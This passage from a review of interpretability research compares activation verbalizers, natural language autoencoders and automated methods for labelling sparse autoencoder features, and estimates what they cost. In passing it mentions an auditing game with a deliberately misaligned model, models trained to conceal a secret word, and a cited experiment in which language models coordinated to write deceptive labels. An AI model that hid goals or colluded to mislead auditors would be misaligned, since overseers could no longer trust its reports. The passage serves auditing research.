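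Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model to check whole claims and rewarded the verbalizer for accurate ones. Applying this reward throughout training reduced false claims but made the descriptions vague and hedged. Applying it only for the last 50 steps improved accuracy with little increase in vagueness. They also found that longer training can make descriptions less useful. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps, but the descriptions later became worse at identifying when a book was written and how the model solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

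### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own. If it recognises from an activation vector that a text is about Japan, it can write "yen" whether or not the model under study represented the currency. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first posted in September 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether two earlier methods reveal anything that the input text does not. Patchscopes inserts an activation vector into a language model's computation without further training, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about activation vectors.

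The first test reused questions that earlier studies had offered as evidence for methods such as LIT and Patchscopes, for example which currency a country uses. LIT answered 64% correctly on average and Patchscopes 38%. Llama 3.1 8B, given only the original text and the question, also answered 64% correctly. Good results on these questions therefore cannot show that a method reads anything beyond the input.

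The team then trained the model under study on biographies of fictional people, which the verbalizer had not seen. When names gave a clue to nationality, LIT identified the person's country in 72% of cases. This fell to 3% when the team shuffled the countries among the people, and to zero when both the names and the countries were invented. With shuffled biographies, the verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the facts the model had learned, so it apparently based its answers on the names.

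The zero is harder to interpret. In a related test, a linear probe trained on the activations identified the invented facts in only 18 to 38% of cases, so the layers under study may not have contained them in an easily readable form. But when the team trained only the verbalizer on the invented people, LIT gave the invented facts in 12 to 45% of cases. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but the facts cannot have come from the other model, which was not trained on them.

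Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, in which the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. Starting from a copy reduces the difference between what the verbalizer and the model know, but makes it harder to tell where a statement comes from. In the auditing game, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned Haiku, which had been trained on fictional documents about flaws in reward models. When the verbalizer mentioned such flaws, the information could have come from the activation vector or from that earlier training. Either would help an auditor find the motive, but only the former would show that the model represented the flaws at that moment. Giving the same verbalizer activation vectors from an ordinary Haiku would help distinguish these possibilities.

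Some evidence suggests that the method can reveal information that the verbalizer doesn't already have. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They had a verbalizer describe the difference between each model's activation vectors and those of its original version. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. A verbalizer trained for the original model would have had no other way to learn the word. However, one word that affects everything a model writes is probably easier to find than a complicated motive.

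Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could identify an essay writer's native language or a book's period better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Evidently, a model's activations can contain information that does not appear in its answers. But the far more capable Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions can add less on these tests when the model is strong.

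Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions revealed if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which can't be determined from the text alone. Denamganaï checked the hint's effect by running the model again without it. A linear probe could detect this effect from the activation vector, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and language models that read them recovered little information about its effect. A description that doesn't mention an influence is therefore poor evidence that there was none.

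### Reading for themes

Anthropic's defence of the method allows for some claims being false. Its researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes, give less weight to single details, and try to confirm what they find by other means. The accuracy figures support giving themes more weight, and the Russian answers show that a theme can lead to a discovery.

A second experiment by Denamganaï, on descriptions of activations in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, also fits this advice. Methods that compared texts with the descriptions had to pick out a true summary of a conversation from among false ones. A score of 0% meant that a method did no better than it did with a description from another conversation, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. When the false summaries described other conversations, the methods that worked scored between 58 and 74% for Qwen. When the false summaries differed from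 the true one in only one or two claims, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. It scored at least 92% when it read the conversation itself instead. Readers can therefore use a description to learn what a conversation is about, but not to tell reliably which of two similar accounts of it is true.

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to confirm findings works best where it is least needed. Researchers can search training data for mistranslated examples, but they have no record of a hidden goal to check a description against unless they planted the goal themselves. Without such a record, an auditor may have only the recurring theme as evidence.

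A claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is also weaker evidence than it seems. The same verbalizer describes every token, and the tokens share most of their context, so a mistake about one is likely to appear in the descriptions of others. The finding that recurring claims are more often true covers only claims about the text. An auditor who keeps reading about a hidden motive could run the verbalizer on similar conversations with a model trained without that motive, and count how often the same theme appears.

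## Attempts to write labels that survive testing

In most of the cases so far, someone wrote the label first and tested it later. OpenAI's experiment with counterexamples was an early exception. Since 2025, several teams have made testing part of the labelling procedure, and they revise or discard labels that fail. The revised labels usually score higher, but sometimes the scores come from the same measures that guided the revision.

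### Harder negative examples

The usual detection test is easy to pass because it mixes texts that activate a feature with random texts that don't. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) instead looks for close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature.

When the negatives are random texts, a model will usually pass the test even if it is given the label "animals" for a feature that fires only on dogs. But if it has to sort five texts about dogs from five about cats and horses, the label fits all ten, so the model gets only five right, no better than guessing.

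Such failures also suggest how to change the label. The paper's method revises labels over several rounds and arranges the revisions in a tree, so it can pursue more than one alternative. It also replaces the usual single sentence with a label made up of separate parts, because single sentences tend to be too broad and to ignore a feature's other meanings. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that both changes improved the labels, and that the close negatives exposed biases in existing labelling methods.

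The difficulty of the negatives depends on how similarity is measured. A search by topic would find text about cats for a dog feature, but might not find "won't" for a feature that fires only on "can't", because sentences with these words need not share a topic. Scores on close negatives also can't be compared with published scores on random ones.

### Several descriptions for one component

Some labels fail because one description cannot cover everything a component responds to. PRISM, a 2025 method by Kopf and others, therefore gives a neuron or feature several descriptions. According to the survey by Feldhus and Kopf, PRISM used Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini as labelling models and scored the descriptions by AUROC and by the difference in average activation, as CoSy does. People also rated, independently of the labelling model, whether components had one meaning or several.

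Scoring each description separately can hide what the others add. Suppose that, out of 10,000 texts, a neuron fires equally strongly on 100 about dogs and 100 about trains. The label "dogs" alone has an inverse AUROC of 0.995, although it misses half of the texts on which the neuron fires. Treating the whole set of descriptions as one prediction and computing its F1 is more informative, because this score rewards a description that covers something new and penalises one that is false. F1 is 0.67 for "dogs", 1 for "dogs or trains", and 0.80 if we add "birds", which is true of another 100 texts where the neuron never fires.

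### Agents that design experiments

The post *automating interpretability with agents* reports that 38% of the labels that EleutherAI's standard software wrote for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 SAE failed a manual check. Some of the failed labels were too broad or too narrow, some described a feature's inputs when its role was to predict the output, some were false, and some were correct but unreadable.

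Labelling agents run experiments to find such errors. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that some features seem beyond human understanding only because earlier studies gave the labeller a single attempt. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes several labels from a feature's ten strongest examples and writes a test sentence for each label. Based on the feature's activation on that sentence, it accepts, rejects or revises the label, or tries another sentence.

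Neuronpedia labeled one feature of the small model Qwen3-4B "English negative contractions using 'n't'". In SAGE's tests, "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, and the new label covers only "can't". For a feature of Gemma 2 2B that fires on locks in computer code, SAGE also tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", which did not activate it.

Han and colleagues compared the new labels with those from Neuronpedia's method for ten features in each of four layers of three models. GPT-5 wrote both sets, so the difference comes from the procedure rather than the labelling model. To measure generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the label alone, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature to more than half of its maximum on the original examples. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on texts the labeller had not seen, which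 include high, medium and low activations.

| Model, averaged over four layers | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy almost doubled overall, but this measure closely resembles the test that SAGE uses to revise its labels. It also favours narrow labels, because the label "poodles" would get a perfect score for a feature that fires on all dogs. Predictive accuracy, which can reveal that error, rose by only 0.07 on average. Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices in the scoring procedure can change such scores, so a small gain might not appear under another procedure. Even after testing, most sentences written from SAGE's labels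 for Qwen did not activate the feature strongly enough to count.

The activations come from the model under study, so GPT-5's approval alone cannot make a false label pass. But GPT-5 chooses which sentences to try, and it would have accepted the label "negative contractions" if it had tested it only with "can't". Some of the final labels are also hard to refute. The one for "can't" includes "moderate activations with occasional spillover", which permits an unstated number of exceptions, as "mostly" does in GPT-4's labels.

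*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses activations to improve the labelling model. In two of its examples, a language model wrote texts based on a feature's Neuronpedia label, and the texts failed to activate the feature. One label was about web development instructions, but the feature responded to the programming language Dart. The other was about third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to illustrate the method's strengths, so they do not show how common such errors are.

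### When a revised label wins by chance

A revised label can also appear better simply because it was picked from several. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the label on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises it to improve the weakest scores. After up to four rounds, the original label and all the revisions are ranked on the same seven measures.

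A revised label came first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five labels were equally good, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time by chance. The paper's detailed results for one layer show that the figures are close to chance.

| Label ranked first | GPT-4o mini (100 features) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (200) | Claude 4 Sonnet (60) | Expected from five equally good labels |
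|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 20.5% | 16.7% | 20% |
| After one revision | 6% | 24.5% | 16.7% | 20% |
| After two | 18% | 17.5% | 21.7% | 20% |
| After three | 19% | 17.5% | 21.7% | 20% |
| After four | 23% | 20% | 23.3% | 20% |

The original label won almost exactly as often as chance predicts with Gemini. With Claude, it won for 10 features when chance predicts 12, and with GPT-4o mini it won more often than any single revision. The agent can stop early, which would leave fewer revisions and lower the 80% of wins that chance predicts for them. The revisions may therefore have a small real advantage, but these win rates are very weak evidence of one. A better test would compare the original with only the final revision, on texts not used during revision.

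Some individual revisions are more convincing. One feature's original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and the revised labels added that the phrasing was informal French. When several labels do about equally well, the agent reports this and classifies the feature as polysemantic. For one such feature, the candidates included "Coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research. Several labels may do equally well because each captures part of what the feature does, or because all are poor.

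### Three labelling models and three experts

Kim and colleagues designed DECODE to let people make the final decision, which agents leave to a language model. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each labelled every feature. Each label received a detection score, a fuzzing score and an embedding score. The embedding score measures how much closer the label is in meaning to texts that activate the feature than to other texts.

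DECODE also measures how far the three labels agree. It splits them into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and computes

`consensus = (1 ÷ 3) × Σ ((labellers in the group − 1) ÷ 2) × (total weight of the group's phrases)`

The sum runs over all groups, and each labeller's phrases have a total weight of 1. If each model writes one phrase, the consensus is 1 when all three agree, 0.33 when two agree, and 0 when none do.

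Three researchers with interpretability experience then each used the system separately for about two hours. They first compared pairs of features with similar directions to find concepts that the SAE had divided arbitrarily. For example, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. This resembles feature absorption. Each feature's label looked correct until an expert saw the two side by side.

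Next, the experts judged whether each remaining feature's label matched its examples. When a label did not match, they decided whether it had missed a pattern or the examples had none. Each expert made between 138 and 168 judgments, and a classifier trained on these judgments sorted the rest of the features. Four of the five categories are failures.

| Category | Source of the failure | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
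|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | None | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Noisy Activation: the examples have no coherent pattern | Feature | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Incoherent Splitting: two features divide a concept arbitrarily | Feature | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Missed Syntax: the labels omit a shared form, such as a prefix | Label | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed Context: the labels omit a shared topic or tone | Label | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

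If these shares are right, the features themselves cause 84 to 90% of the failures, and better labelling could help only 5 to 9% of all features. Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should retrain the SAE before refining the labelling prompts.

The shares are rough estimates. Expert 1 put only two features in Missed Context by hand, and the classifier added 729 more. To check the results, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 independently labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised. The researcher then settled the final labels with access to Claude's reasons. Averaged over the five categories, the experts' judgments had an F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 against these labels, while the classifiers' had only 0.23 to 0.29. Many of the 233 features are ambiguous, so the classifiers may do better on the rest. All three experts found that noisy features were the main problem,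 and this finding is more reliable than the exact percentages.

A feature in this category may also have a function that its examples don't reveal. Liu and Deng found features that mainly affect where the model attends, and Kim and colleagues accept that features best described by their outputs may need a separate category.

When automatic scores replaced the experts, only 10% of the noisy features were categorized correctly, and 58% counted as well explained. The experts identified 67 to 87% of the noisy features. A stricter threshold might have caught more, because the automatic version accepted a label if its average score reached 0.35, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

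### What the experts said

The experts made little use of the scores. One ignored them because they seemed to reflect how ambiguous the examples were, and another said they hardly influenced any decision. The third used them to confirm that a label was good but never changed a judgment because of them.

All three found it hardest to decide why a label had failed. One said that "surface-level patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones". An expert who had previously evaluated features in spreadsheets said that "having a tool like this would have been much more convenient". Another wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature fired. DECODE doesn't allow this, so a user who sees that every example is about dogs cannot check whether the feature also fires on cats. Some features counted as well explained may therefore have labels that are too broad.

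### Why three models can agree on a wrong label

DECODE treats agreement between labelling models as a sign of reliability, as social scientists do when several people code the same interviews. This works best if the models make different mistakes. But language models learn from much of the same text, and examples that mislead one may also mislead the others. In an earlier example, Llama said a feature was about people who train others, when it fired on the word "trainers" even where the word meant shoes. Two other models could easily have made the same mistake.

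If three models each mislabel 30% of features and their errors are independent, all three are right for 34.3% of features and all wrong for 2.7%, so at most about 7% of unanimous labels are wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the models share errors. Suppose the examples lead all three models to the same wrong label for 20% of features, and each model errs independently on 12.5% of the rest. Each model is still wrong 30% of the time, but about 27% of unanimous labels are wrong (ignoring independent errors that happen to match), which is hardly better than relying on a single model.

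Kim and colleagues recognise this risk and add the three scores as a check. Two of these depend on Llama, which also wrote one of the labels. The experts are a more independent check, but agreement between models can influence them too. One expert read the models' common phrases before the examples. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and the expert rejected the labels after finding few matches. The expert later noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed this judgment and two others like it. The two experts who looked at the examples first did not have this problem.

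Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels. Using several labellers offers little protection if they share a reason to mislead.

### Bad labels and bad features

FADE, a 2025 method subtitled "Why bad descriptions happen to good features", uses four measures to distinguish faults in a description from faults in the feature. Two of the measures Feldhus and Kopf list are responsiveness (whether inputs that fit the description activate the feature) and purity (whether inputs that activate the feature fit the description). FADE also tests the description by steering the model with the feature.

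These measures help locate a fault, but the same result can have different causes. The label "animals" for a dog feature would have low responsiveness and high purity. So would the label "words starting with S" for a feature that has lost "short" and a few other words to absorption. A narrower label would fix the first case. In the second, the missing words have no concept in common, so the fault is in the feature. Telling these cases apart requires checking which inputs fail to activate the feature.

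If one label fails and another succeeds for the same feature, as with "Hates", the problem was the label. If every label fails, the feature may be incoherent, or nobody may have found the right description. The test by Paulo and Belrose can help distinguish these cases because it needs no label. If people can reliably pick out the one text that does not activate a feature, its activations follow a recognisable pattern, and a low label score is probably due to a poor label.

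### The price of a tested label

EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that automatically interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 (0.09 cents per feature) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.57 cents per feature). SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, ten turns would cost about 27 cents per feature, or $265,000 for a million features.

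Human judgment costs far more. DECODE's three sessions of three hours cost 630 dollars at 70 dollars an hour, or about 2.70 dollars for each of the 233 features that the experts categorised by hand. The experts took 45 to 56 seconds on average to judge whether a feature's labels were adequate. At that rate, one person would need 205 to 254 hours to judge all 16,384 features, which would cost more than 14,000 dollars.

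Few uses require every label to be reliable. A monitor may depend on a single feature, and the main boxes in a circuit diagram may depend on a few dozen. Researchers could label a whole dictionary of features cheaply to find candidates, then use new test inputs and human judges to check only the labels on which a conclusion depends.
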